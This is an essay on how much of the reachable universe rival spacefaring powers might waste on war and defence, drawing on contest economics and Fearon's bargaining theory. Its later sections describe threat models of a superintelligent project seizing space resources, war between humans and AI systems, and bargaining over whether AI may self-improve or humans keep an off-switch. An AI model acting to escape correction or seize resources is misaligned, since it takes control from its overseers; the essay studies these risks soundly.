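# War and Defensive Spending Among Spacefaring Powers: How Much of the Cosmos Could Conflict Waste?

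## Cosmic resources, rival powers and what counts as waste

A civilization that learns to travel between the stars could eventually draw on the matter and energy of billions of galaxies. These resources might be divided among human states and factions, AI systems with their own aims, or civilizations from other planets, each defending its share against the rest. A *power* is any actor that can hold and defend resources in space. Where several powers coexist, they will probably use some of their resources to fight, deter and guard against one another instead of to produce anything worth having.

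Nobody has observed an interstellar war, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from the economics of conflict, the record of armies and police on Earth, physics and, to a surprising degree, rough calculations and arguments on internet forums.

### The cosmic endowment

The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, and most galaxies are already out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that something leaving Earth now could affect a region containing about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The entry *Cosmic endowment* in Arbital, an online reference work, gives a lower figure of about 4 × 10²⁰ stars within reach of actual probes. A difference in travel speed could by itself explain a gap of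 that size, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. Ships at a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth as much as ships close to it.

How much of this anyone could use is even less certain. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and both may be useless. But stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7% of its mass as light on the way in, so a civilization that fed a star's matter into a black hole might get far more energy from it than the star would give off by shining.

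The Kardashev scale is the usual measure for civilizations of this size. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 to class civilizations by whether they command the power of a planet (type I), a star (type II) or a galaxy (type III). Ord adds a level at each end, one for the earliest cities and one for the whole affectable universe.

| Level | Scope | Power in watts |
|---|---|---|
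| K0 | Mesopotamia at the dawn of writing | about 10⁸ |
| (humanity now) | | about 10¹³ |
| K1 | the sunlight that falls on Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| K2 | the Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| K3 | the light of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| K4 | the affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |

A civilization would most likely reach the stellar level by building a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of separate solar collectors orbiting a star in such numbers that they catch much of its light. Stuart Armstrong's talk *The far future of intelligent life* proposes taking Mercury apart for the raw material. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a layer about half a millimetre thick, which is plenty for mirrors. Even a partial swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would supply some 30 billion times the power that humanity uses today.

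In a passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reposted online as *How big is the cosmic endowment*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives the stars could support. He imagined energy collectors around stars powering computers that run human minds as software, and arrived at a minimum of 10⁵⁸ lives of a hundred years each, provided that no aliens are in the way. One reader replied that human-like lives may be the wrong unit for whatever ends up living out there, and that a number gives false precision to something people know very little about. That criticism seems fair, but conflict waste is a share of the total, and one can reason about a share without knowing the total to within a factor of a thousand.

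### Why several powers might share it

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describe how self-copying probes could settle the universe. Each probe would weigh perhaps 30 grams, or 500 tons at the very most. It would land in another galaxy, copy itself using local rock, and then build whatever else its makers want. Launching enough probes to begin settling the whole reachable universe would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output. The scheme assumes that humans can learn to do anything nature does and that machines can take over any task.

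Advanced AI would make the assumption about machines true, perhaps soon. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, that if AI drives explosive industrial growth, settlement beyond the solar system could begin within years or decades, and that early settlers would claim nearly everything that will ever be available. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists space governance among the grand challenges of advanced AI, alongside AI takeover and new weapons.

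Sending probes to other galaxies takes so little energy that more than one power could do it. Armstrong and Sandberg put the energy needed at six hours of the Sun's full output, which an actor with only a thousandth of that output could save up in about 250 days. A state, a company or an AI system that came a distant second in the solar system could therefore still send probes to every galaxy within reach.

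There are already modest signs of rivalry. In January 2026 the rocket company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, which it described as a first step towards a Kardashev II civilization, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The satellites would be a very small step towards one. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reported that the FCC approved the plan that November, with half the satellites due in orbit by late 2038, and described an emerging competition with China. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has a podcast episode on a US–China race to industrialise the solar system, in which starting early secures scarce orbital slots and gives more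 chances to learn from failure.

A head start might also leave one power without rivals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers it plausible, though speculative, that the first project to build superintelligence could seize the resources of space and block everyone else. MacAskill's *How to make the future better* warns that resources within the solar system could give one country or company more power than the rest of the world combined. Jordan Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future* divides the contest into stages for the Earth, the Sun and the galaxy. In Stone's model, self-copying industry grows so fast that a small lead gives the first builder of a Dyson swarm about five times its rival's energy after some 36 years. Stone expects the contest to be decided on Earth or around the Sun, and regards it as a failure if it reaches the galaxy, because that leads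 to conflict and wasted resources.

Readers of Stone's post disputed this. One argued that factions with the same technology would never let a year's gap open, because each would know the consequences, so several powers would stay level. Another pointed out that almost none of the machinery exists yet and that the people working on its parts are few and short of money. Stone estimates that construction will start between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years, but admits that this is a subjective opinion. Nobody can rule out a single winner, but there could be several powers if the race is close or if there are civilisations from elsewhere.

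### Three channels of waste

*Conflict waste* is the part of the endowment that would have gone to better use if the powers had nothing to fear from one another. Powers can waste resources this way by destroying them, by using them for arms and guarding, and by putting what remains to safer but less valuable uses.

War most obviously wastes resources through destruction. It can reduce a ring of energy collectors to debris, and fuel burnt in weapons can't be recovered, even though the total energy is conserved. Debris can be rebuilt into collectors, so the lasting loss is only what nobody recovers, plus the output lost in the meantime.

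Arms and guarding use resources even without any fighting. Jay Olson's *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) relays a scenario in which a superintelligence cares only about its home galaxy but still expands, partly to build ever stronger fortifications around it. Such fortifications could use up most of a universe. Only spending that hostile powers make necessary counts as waste from conflict, so a shield against dust and stray rocks does not. A warship lost in battle counts only once, when its owner builds it.

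Waste is harder to see when a power uses resources less productively in order to be safer. Ord points out that an expanding civilization could hide from others by putting off all visible activity in each galaxy until light from there can no longer escape the region it will settle. Even without firing a weapon or building a fortress, it would lose the starlight that escaped while it waited, though Ord suspects this loss would be small for a patient civilization. Stone describes something similar close to home. One power can shade another's collectors by building nearer to the Sun, so powers that distrust each other have a reason to crowd into orbits they would otherwise avoid, where getting rid of heat takes more resources and the material eventually melts.

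The three losses combine by multiplication. Let D be the share of resources destroyed for good, G the share of the remainder that goes to arms and guarding, and L the share of value lost because the powers use the rest in safer but poorer ways. Then

surviving fraction = (1 − D) × (1 − G) × (1 − L).

With D at 2%, G at 5% and L at 3%, the surviving fraction is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 90.3%. Adding the shares would give a loss of 10% instead of 9.7%, a small difference that becomes important when the shares are large. If each channel took half, addition would give an impossible loss of 150%, while multiplication gives a surviving fraction of one eighth.

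G and L can last as long as the powers do, which is usually not true of D. Together, G and L make up a power's *defensive overhead*, the share of its resources it permanently gives up to stay safe from attack.

The amount wasted depends heavily on how long the waste lasts. Suppose a civilization would use its resources at a steady rate for ten billion years, but a war stops all useful work everywhere for a million years, several times as long as our species has existed, before everything recovers. The war wastes 0.01% of the total. If it also delays expansion by a million years, Ord's figures imply that another 0.02% of the galaxies would slip out of reach. Even if peace held throughout, a defensive overhead of 5% over the same ten billion years would use as much output as 500 million years of total stoppage would lose. That is more than a hundred times the loss from the war, including the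 delay.

But this comparison depends on whether galaxies damaged by war become usable again. A war that left 8% of the galaxies permanently unusable would waste more than the 5% overhead, no matter how quickly it ended.

### Losses of other kinds

Conquest in itself transfers resources rather than wasting them. If one power takes a galaxy from another intact, the galaxy can still be used, and the waste is the fleets on both sides and whatever they destroyed. An observer may prefer the previous owner's plans for the galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the best uses of a given stock of resources are probably far better than almost all others, so who wins could matter more than what the fighting consumed. But that judgement depends on one's goals, and the conqueror would count the same transfer as a gain. Both powers could in principle agree that waste is a loss, and both could be better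 off without it.

Delay also loses galaxies, whatever its cause. Ord estimates that about three become unreachable every year, or one part in five billion of those within reach. At that rate, a delay of 100 million years would lose about 2%, and a permanent overhead of 5% loses as much as setting out roughly 250 million years late. Delay counts as conflict waste only where the threat of attack causes it. A civilization that waits because it wants better engines or more time to think is making an ordinary trade-off.

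Extinction takes away everything at once, and the literature treats it separately. MacAskill distinguishes the chance of surviving this century from the value of the future if we do survive, and offers as an illustration an 80% chance of survival followed by a future less than 10% as good as it could have been. A war that kills everyone lowers the chance of survival. Conflict waste lowers the value of the futures in which somebody is left. (If one power wipes out another and inherits its stars intact, the resource account shows a transfer. That is a good reason not to take the resource account for the whole of morality.)

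A universe at perfect peace could still be filled with things of little worth if its inhabitants chose their goals poorly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. With five factors, each averages a half and the product averages about 0.03. Losing 10% to conflict looks small next to such shortfalls, but it would still remove a tenth of whatever value the other factors left.

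### What the sums assume about value

Conflict that wastes 10% of the resources destroys 10% of the value only if value rises in proportion to resources, so that twice as many galaxies, equally well used, are twice as good. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such views linear. Someone who adds up wellbeing across all lives will hold a view close to linear. Many people don't hold such a view, and find it odd to say that a flourishing Milky Way achieves only one part in 20 billion of what was possible.

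Suppose instead that value rises steeply at first and then levels off, so that using a fraction x of the endowment has a value of 1 − e^(−10x). Full use scores 0.99995 and 90% use scores 0.99988, so the same 10% loss of resources now reduces value by less than one part in ten thousand. Sandberg told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that, by his calculation, solar panels over part of the Sahara could power the whole of humanity in software form. People content with that might lose nothing if war wasted a billion galaxies, provided the fighting didn't damage their power supply.

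But levelling off doesn't always make the loss from conflict small. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe is vast and full of other civilizations, then Earth's descendants add only a tiny fraction to the total. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the value lost is again proportional to the resources wasted. The loss approaches zero only if the ceiling applies to the difference our own civilization makes and is fairly low, and they find views of that type hard to defend on other grounds.

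Accounting for suffering increases the estimated loss. So far a wasted resource has counted as zero, as if it had sat idle, but war also produces pain and terror, and perhaps minds made to suffer as a threat. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering deserve between four and ten times the weight of comparable goods. On those weights, using a resource to make bad lives instead of equally intense good ones loses between 5 and 11 times as much value as leaving it idle. If a thousandth of the endowment were used that way, the loss would be between 0.5% and 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

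Some views on which value levels off are harsher because they add up the good and the bad separately. Once the good is close to its ceiling, more of it cannot make up for anything bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that on a natural version of this view, with good and bad weighted equally, a civilization spread over 10²² stars would fall short of half the best feasible value if it used one star system's worth of resources for bad ends. Someone who holds this view should worry far more about one small, cruel war than about a 5% overhead in every galaxy.

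## How much rivals spend when no one can enforce a division

The defensive overhead of 5% in the examples so far was an assumption. Economists who study conflict try to derive such figures from what each side stands to gain. In their models, a power can use its resources to produce something or to take what others have and protect its own. Gordon Tullock's papers of 1967 and 1980 dealt with a peaceful version called *rent-seeking*, in which firms and lobbyists spend money to win favours instead of producing anything. Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas and others then applied the same mathematics to armed conflict. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, treat wars, lawsuits and lobbying as one phenomenon, because in each the parties spend resources on efforts that work against each other.

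Most of these models assume anarchy, meaning that no higher authority can enforce an agreement, so each power keeps only what it can defend. This is a reasonable starting assumption for powers separated by light years.

### The contest success function

A *contest* is a game in which each side's share of a prize depends on how much it spends relative to its rivals. The *contest success function* is the rule that turns spending into shares. In Tullock's version, if there are n sides and side i spends cᵢ, then

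share of i = cᵢ^m / (c₁^m + c₂^m + … + cₙ^m).

Hirshleifer (1989) notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the result of a contest can be either a share of the prize or a chance of winning all of it. Which of these it is doesn't matter to a power that values a 50% chance of a galaxy as much as half a galaxy for certain.

The exponent m measures how strongly extra spending increases a rival's share of the prize. If m is zero, spending has no effect and everyone gets the same share. If one of two rivals spends twice as much as the other, it wins 52% of the prize when m is 0.1, 67% when m is 1, and 89% when m is 3. As m grows without limit, the bigger spender's share approaches 100%. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls m the decisiveness parameter and considers it crucial to the outcome. The more chance affects who wins, the lower m is.

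In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) derived the formula from a few axioms. The key axiom requires that the odds between two rivals don't depend on what third parties spend. Corchón finds this axiom debatable in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field. The lack of data is a bigger problem. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) knew of no empirical estimates of any contest success function, so any value of m for a war in space is a guess.

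### What each side spends

Suppose n identical powers compete for a prize worth V. Each gets its share of the prize minus what it spends:

payoff of i = V × cᵢ^m / S − cᵢ, where S is the sum of every side's c^m.

A power takes the others' spending as given and keeps spending until one more unit brings in exactly one more unit of prize. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero gives

V × m × cᵢ^(m−1) × (S − cᵢ^m) / S² = 1.

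Since the powers are identical, look for an outcome in which they all spend the same amount, c. Then S is n × c^m, and S − c^m is (n − 1) × c^m. Almost all the c's cancel, leaving

m(n − 1)V / (n²c) = 1, so c = mV(n − 1)/n².

Together, the n rivals spend n times as much, or mV(n − 1)/n. These spending levels are a Nash equilibrium, meaning no power can do better by changing its own spending alone. Each ends up with 1/n of the prize, the same share it would have had if all had spent nothing and divided the prize equally.

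| Rivals | Each spends, m = 0.1 | All spend, m = 0.1 | Each spends, m = 1 | All spend, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% of V | 5% of V | 25% of V | 50% of V |
| 10 | 0.9% | 9% | 9% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.099% | 9.9% | 0.99% | 99% |

For a fixed prize, the decisiveness of spending, m, affects total spending far more than the number of rivals does. Going from two rivals to a hundred about doubles the total, while raising m from 0.1 to 1 multiplies it by ten.

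The derivation assumes that the rivals are risk-neutral, value the prize equally and have the same constant cost per unit of effort. Corchón proves that there is then exactly one equilibrium if m is no more than 1. Each rival must also own enough to spend c. The formula still holds for m above 1 as long as no power would do better by staying out, which means that m can't exceed n/(n − 1), or 2 when there are two rivals.

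The formula no longer works past that limit. At m = 3, it implies that two rivals together spend 150% of the prize, when either could do better by spending nothing. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, show that the rivals instead randomise their spending and on average never spend more than the prize is worth. But they may well spend all of it. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), rivals waste the whole prize in equilibrium whenever m is 2 or more.

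People in laboratory experiments behave roughly like this. Baye and colleagues discuss an experiment by Millner and Pratt in which pairs of players competed for eight dollars. With m at 1, they spent 56% of the prize on average, compared with a predicted 50%, and a follow-up experiment suggested that risk aversion could explain the gap. With m at 3, they spent 84%. The stakes were far smaller than a galaxy, but the experiments at least suggest that the waste isn't an artefact of assuming perfectly rational players.

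### Two powers and two galaxies

In 2026 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, applied this reasoning to space in an online discussion titled *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Strategy-stealing is the idea that a group can keep its share of influence by copying whatever its rivals do. Another participant doubted that a power could win more of the universe by burning more resources, and Dai answered with a toy game.

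Powers A and B each own half of Galaxy 1. They compete for Galaxy 2 by using up what they own, and each keeps whatever it doesn't spend. A's payoff, in galaxies, is

(0.5 − cA) + cA/(cA + cB).

This is the contest above with two rivals, m = 1 and a prize of one galaxy. Setting the derivative of A's expected payoff with respect to cA to zero gives cB/(cA + cB)² = 1. If both rivals spend the same amount c, this becomes 1/(4c) = 1, so each spends c = 0.25 galaxies.

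We can check this by trying other amounts. If B spends 0.25, A ends up with 0.50 by spending nothing, 0.69 by spending 0.10, 0.75 by spending 0.25, and about 0.72 by spending 0.40. So A spends 0.25, half of what it owns, and so does B. They split Galaxy 2 evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had split it without spending anything, they would have finished with 1.0 each. Together they lose half a galaxy, a quarter of the total.

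Mutual restraint would be better for both, but it isn't stable. If they agree to spend only 0.01 each and both comply, each ends with 0.99. If A cheats and spends 0.09 while B still spends 0.01, A takes 90% of Galaxy 2 and ends with 1.31, leaving B with 0.59. B has the same incentive to cheat, and both know this.

The share lost depends on how many powers compete and how much each owns at the start. If ten powers each own a tenth of Galaxy 1, each would spend 0.09 of a galaxy out of its 0.10, and 45% of the two galaxies would be lost. If two powers start with only 0.05 of a galaxy each, they would spend everything they have, but that is only 9% of the total including the prize. The second case looks more like the beginning of space settlement, when the powers own parts of one solar system and the prize is billions of galaxies. But if they could spend each galaxy they won on the next contest,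 the losses would grow.

### What brings the spending down

With m at 0.1, Dai's two powers would spend 0.025 each and lose 2.5% of the total instead of 25%. The participant who disagreed with Dai argued that a tiny fraction of a power's resources can launch an enormous number of probes at close to the speed of light, which amounts to arguing for a low m. The game assumes that extra spending wins more territory, but whether it does is a question of physics.

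Spending also falls if the powers have already settled most claims. For a fixed prize, the share of all resources lost is m(n − 1)/n times the share that is contested. In Dai's game that share is half. If two powers had secure claims to 99% of everything and fought over the last 1%, they would waste only 0.5% of all resources, even with m at 1.

Spending is much higher in the opposite case, where nothing is secure. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a "guns versus butter" model of this case, in which two powers turn some of their resources into arms and the rest into useful output, then contest all the output. Each puts m/(m + 1) of its resources into arms, which is 50% if m is 1 and 9% if m is 0.1. Repeating the derivation for n powers gives m(n − 1)/(1 + m(n − 1)), so the share now rises steeply with the number of rivals. Even with m at 0.1, ten powers would spend 47% of their resources on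 arms and a hundred would spend 91%.

A power with 99 equal rivals keeps only 1% of what it produces, so it gives up very little by making weapons instead. This holds only if every power can reach all the others' output, which seems unlikely across billions of light years, and if all of that output is open to seizure. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) uses a model in which rivals compete for only part of what they jointly produce. If that part is a tenth, two powers with m at 1 would spend 5% of their resources on arms instead of 50%.

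Spending also falls when one side has an advantage. Skaperdas and Vaidya add a term to the formula to represent superior technology or favourable geography. If each unit spent by a star's current owner counts nine times as much as a unit spent by the challenger, and m is 1, each side spends 9% of the prize instead of 25%. The challenger spends less because it is unlikely to win, and the owner can then spend less too.

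Bargaining is the most obvious remedy, but it removes only some of the waste. Two powers that settle peacefully avoid the destruction of war, but they still have a reason to arm because the better-armed side can insist on a larger share. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that when the sides can't sign binding contracts on arms, they arm even if they expect to settle. Dai's two powers could each burn a quarter of a galaxy on warships and then divide Galaxy 2 without fighting. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, how much rivals spend on arms depends on the bargaining rules and norms they share. Dai accepts that negotiation might be easy but still expects whoever can credibly threaten to burn resources to gain over more cautious or altruistic parties. Rivals may also fail to reach a bargain, for reasons these models mostly leave out.

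Part of the gloom comes from the formula itself. If both sides spend nothing, the smallest possible outlay by one of them raises its share from half to everything, so total disarmament can never be an equilibrium, however small m is. Hirshleifer regards this as a crucial flaw, since peace and surrender do sometimes happen. He proposes a different function, in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio:

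share of side 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(c₂ − c₁))),

where k does a similar job to m. Starting from zero, the first unit of spending now gains only kV/4, so neither side bothers to arm if kV is 4 or less. In one of Hirshleifer's examples k is 0.04, both sides value the prize at 100, and peace holds. If one side values the prize at 400 instead, it spends about 66 and takes 93%, while the other gives up without spending anything and still keeps 7%.

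Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to fit an open battlefield with full information, and the difference formula to fit wars with refuges and poor information. Space probably has plenty of refuges, which favours the difference formula, the more peaceful of the two. But even under that formula, peace depends on the size of the prize. In Hirshleifer's example kV is exactly 4, so if both sides valued the prize at more than 100, at least one of them would arm. A contest over a billion galaxies would stay peaceful only if k were extraordinarily small.

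### The paradox of power

The rivals discussed so far have mostly been equals. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that when one rival is richer, the poorer one often gains ground rather than falling further behind. The poorer side has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting, because it has little output of its own to lose and could capture some of its rich neighbour's.

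The guns-versus-butter model gives an extreme version. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if two powers are equally productive, each spends m/(m + 1) of the *average* of their two endowments on arms, regardless of how much it owns itself. They therefore arm equally and end up with equal shares. The table shows the results for m = 1 when the two powers own two galaxies in total.

| A and B start with | A spends | B spends | A ends with | B ends with | Total lost |
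|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 32% |

When A starts with 1.4 and B with 0.6, B puts 83% of its resources into arms and A only 36%, which is about 0.5 each. Moderate inequality doesn't change the total waste. Greater inequality does, once the poorer side has too little to match the richer side's spending. This happens when it owns less than m/(m + 2) of what the richer side owns, or a third if m is 1. If B starts with only 0.2, it spends everything on arms, and A can stay ahead while spending less than before. The total waste drops to 32%, yet B still more than doubles its holdings.

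Decisive conflict favours the richer side. The threshold rises from a third to a half if m, the decisiveness of conflict, is 2, and keeps rising with m. Hirshleifer likewise concludes that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough.

Differences in productivity are more troubling, because the power that makes better use of resources gets the smaller share of the output. Suppose A is four times as good as B at turning resources into something worthwhile. Then A gives up more by arming, so it arms half as much as B and, with m at 1, ends up with a third of the output.

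Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith's later chapter in a handbook of experimental economics, also titled *The Paradox of Power*, supports the idea that poorer contenders often improve their position. But this isn't a general law. Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that the equal outcome may disappear under other assumptions about production. In *The paradox of power revisited*, Cruz and Torrens (2019) model groups that fight each other while their members fight over the spoils. They find that the paradox holds inside the groups but not between them. If rival powers in space are more like the groups than the members, the rich may do better than the simple model implies.

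A power may not compete at all if its disadvantage is less efficient weapons rather than less wealth. In Corchón's model of unequal rivals for a fixed prize, with m at 1, a side drops out if its costs are too far above the others'. If ten equally efficient powers were competing, an eleventh that had to pay 12% more for the same military effect would spend nothing. With only two competing, a third would stay out if its costs were at least double theirs. So a hundred powers would waste 99% of a prize only if they were almost exactly equal in efficiency.

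## Why wars happen when both sides would gain from a settlement

The spending models assume a contest. But two powers that could foresee the result of a war could divide the prize accordingly and keep what they would have lost by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) calls this the central puzzle about war. An explanation has to show what stops the two sides from agreeing on a settlement they both prefer. It isn't enough to show that the winner might gain more than it loses, or that no authority exists to prevent the war.

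Fearon looks for explanations that hold even if each side is rational and acts as a single unit. These explanations matter most for AI systems and distant civilizations, which may not share human failings.

### The bargaining range

Suppose powers A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, both measured as shares of the prize. On average, war leaves A with p − a and B with 1 − p − b. A prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than p − a. B prefers any division that leaves it more than 1 − p − b, which means that A gets less than p + b. Both sides therefore do better than by fighting if A's share x satisfies

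p − a < x < p + b.

These divisions make up the *bargaining range*. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, so there is room for a deal whenever war has any cost.

Take a dispute over 100 galaxies that A would have a 60% chance of winning, at a cost of 5 galaxies to A and 10 to B. War is worth 55 galaxies to A and 30 to B on average, and the missing 15 are wasted. Any settlement that gives A between 55 and 70 is better for both, although it doesn't spare them the cost of staying armed afterwards. The range widens as war grows costlier:

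| Galaxies that war costs each side | Settlements both prefer (A's share) | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 to 61 | 2 |
| 5 | 55 to 65 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 to 80 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 to 100 | 80 |

More destructive weapons therefore widen the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war. But the width of that range depends on how large the losses are relative to the prize. Wrecking half the solar system would be a tiny loss compared with billions of galaxies, so if such a war could decide who gets the cosmic endowment, the range might be so narrow that a small obstacle would prevent a settlement. The exception is a war that might destroy both sides, because its expected losses include a chance of losing the whole prize.

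Fearon also points out that if both sides dislike gambling, there is a range of settlements that both prefer to war, even when war wastes no resources. A power with the levelling-off curve used earlier would rather have 7% of the endowment for certain than a coin toss for everything, so two such powers could agree on almost any division. Powers whose values are linear have only the waste from fighting as a reason to settle.

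### Hidden strength and bluffing

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at p and B puts its own chance at r, A insists on at least p − a and B on at least r − b. They can both be satisfied only if

p + r − 1 < a + b,

so their excess optimism has to be smaller than the combined cost of war. In the dispute over 100 galaxies, suppose B thinks it has a 50% chance when A thinks B's chance is 40%. A wants at least 55 galaxies and B at least 40, which leaves 5 to bargain over. If B puts its chance at 60%, it wants at least 50, and the two demands add up to 105.

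Rational powers with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so such a disagreement requires secrets. Both sides could gain by sharing theirs, but each also gains by seeming stronger or more determined than it is. Fearon shows that talk alone has no effect in a simple bargaining game. If A demanded less whenever B claimed to be willing to fight, B would make that claim whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing from it.

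War can happen even when the two sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose each has an even chance of winning and war would cost A 5% of the prize. B's cost could be anything from 0 to 20%, all equally likely, and only B knows what it is. A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand of 0.5 + d. B fights if its cost is less than d, which has a probability of 5d, so A's expected payoff is

5d × 0.45 + (1 − 5d) × (0.5 + d) = 0.5 + 0.75d − 5d².

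This is highest when d is 0.075. A therefore demands 57.5% and runs a 37.5% risk of war, even though B would certainly have accepted a demand for 50%. The expected waste is about 3.3% of the prize. If war cost A 20% instead of 5%, A would demand only 50% and there would be no war.

A power can prove its resolve by doing something that a weaker or less determined power would avoid, such as mobilising troops or tying its reputation to a public promise. These signals are informative partly because they raise the risk of war. Sometimes even they don't help. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe its claims about its army, and revealing its plan for winning would have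 ruined the plan.

Fearon doubts that hidden military strength often causes wars. If it did, leaders should lower their own estimate of winning when a rival refuses to back down, and he knows of no clear case where they did. Ordinary misjudgement may explain more of the disagreements about who would win than secrets do. *War Is in the Error Term*, by another political scientist, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Most rivals have secrets most of the time without fighting, so on this view, whether a particular dispute ends in war is a matter of chance.

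In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between humans and AI systems. Nobody can work out an AI system's chances of victory from its test scores, or its plans from its inner workings, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AI systems to learn from. A biological weapon may have no effect on an AI system. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently, and human leaders may be overconfident because they can only imagine AI as a docile servant.

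Goldstein's argument covers only AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity, since a vastly stronger system would no more need to bargain with humans than humans need to bargain with ants. Readers of a summary posted online, also titled *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, doubted that AI would stay at that level for long. Another reader objected that neither humans nor AI systems are likely to form a united side. Goldstein replied that the argument requires only one AI system, or several acting together, to become powerful enough to compete with states. Several of Goldstein's reasons are also weaker when applied to two AI powers, which might well understand each other better than either understands humans.

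AI systems might even be able to make copies of themselves for rivals to examine. Jesse Clifton suggests this in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), which considers conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities or more. If powers can prove their strength, the strongest will do so, then the next strongest will too, so as not to look weaker than it is, and so on, until rivals conclude that any power that offers no proof is weak.

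This unravelling can fail if proving strength also reveals a vulnerability. A power might then let a copy of its rival inspect a copy of itself and report back only what the two need to reach a bargain, or it might disclose its secrets only to a rival that has bound itself not to exploit them. Clifton reports that a peaceful outcome is always available to agents that can make this kind of conditional deal, so powers that fail to reach peace must be unable to carry one out. Complex civilizations may face this limit, because the only way to learn how hard one would fight might be to run simulations that take a lot of computation, and a rival could not easily check that it had received the true code.

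Distance makes it harder for rival powers to assess each other's capabilities. A power could count another's Dyson swarms by telescope but would learn little about the software they run. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that satellites today can spot a rival's data centre but can't show which algorithms it is running. A copy of the software sent for inspection from 10,000 light years away would be at least 10,000 years out of date when it arrived.

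### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even if neither side has secrets, a deal that is good for both may fail because one of them couldn't be trusted to keep it later. This is a *commitment problem*, and shifting power is the most important case. In Fearon's model, one side is growing stronger, and the other attacks before its rival gains more power.

Suppose a disputed region yields one unit of output per period, and both sides value output 10% less for each period they have to wait. The region's entire output is then worth 10 units today. A has a 30% chance of winning a war now and a 70% chance from the next period on. A war would cost each side one unit. If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1, or 6 units. If B waits, A will demand 80% of the output from the next period on, and B will accept because war would by then be no better. B's remaining 20% is worth 1.8 units today. A can add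 at most all of the current output, which brings B's total to only 2.8 units, so B attacks now.

Both sides know that a permanent split of 30% for A and 70% for B would have given them 3 and 7 units, compared with 2 and 6 from war. But A can't credibly promise to keep accepting 30% once it could get 80%. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not a later attack.

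Small shifts in power do less harm. If A's chance rose only from 30% to 34%, current output would be enough to buy B off and peace would hold. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon on how bargaining can still work when power shifts gradually. The rising side can also reduce the risk of war by giving away some of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains, which made preventive war less attractive.

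Advanced AI is worrying here because its progress could be fast and uneven. Goldstein points to sudden jumps in ability and to AI systems that improve themselves. Some compromises would also shift power. If humans and AI systems argue over whether the AI may improve itself, or whether humans may keep an off-switch, any concession makes one side weaker in the next dispute. The essay on competition over advanced AI puts the chance above 50% that a country that develops superintelligence alone will gain a decisive advantage over all others. Nobody could then hold that country to its earlier promises, so its rivals may see a case for attacking first, even if it sincerely intends to share the benefits. Transparency could backfire by showing rivals how far behind they are.

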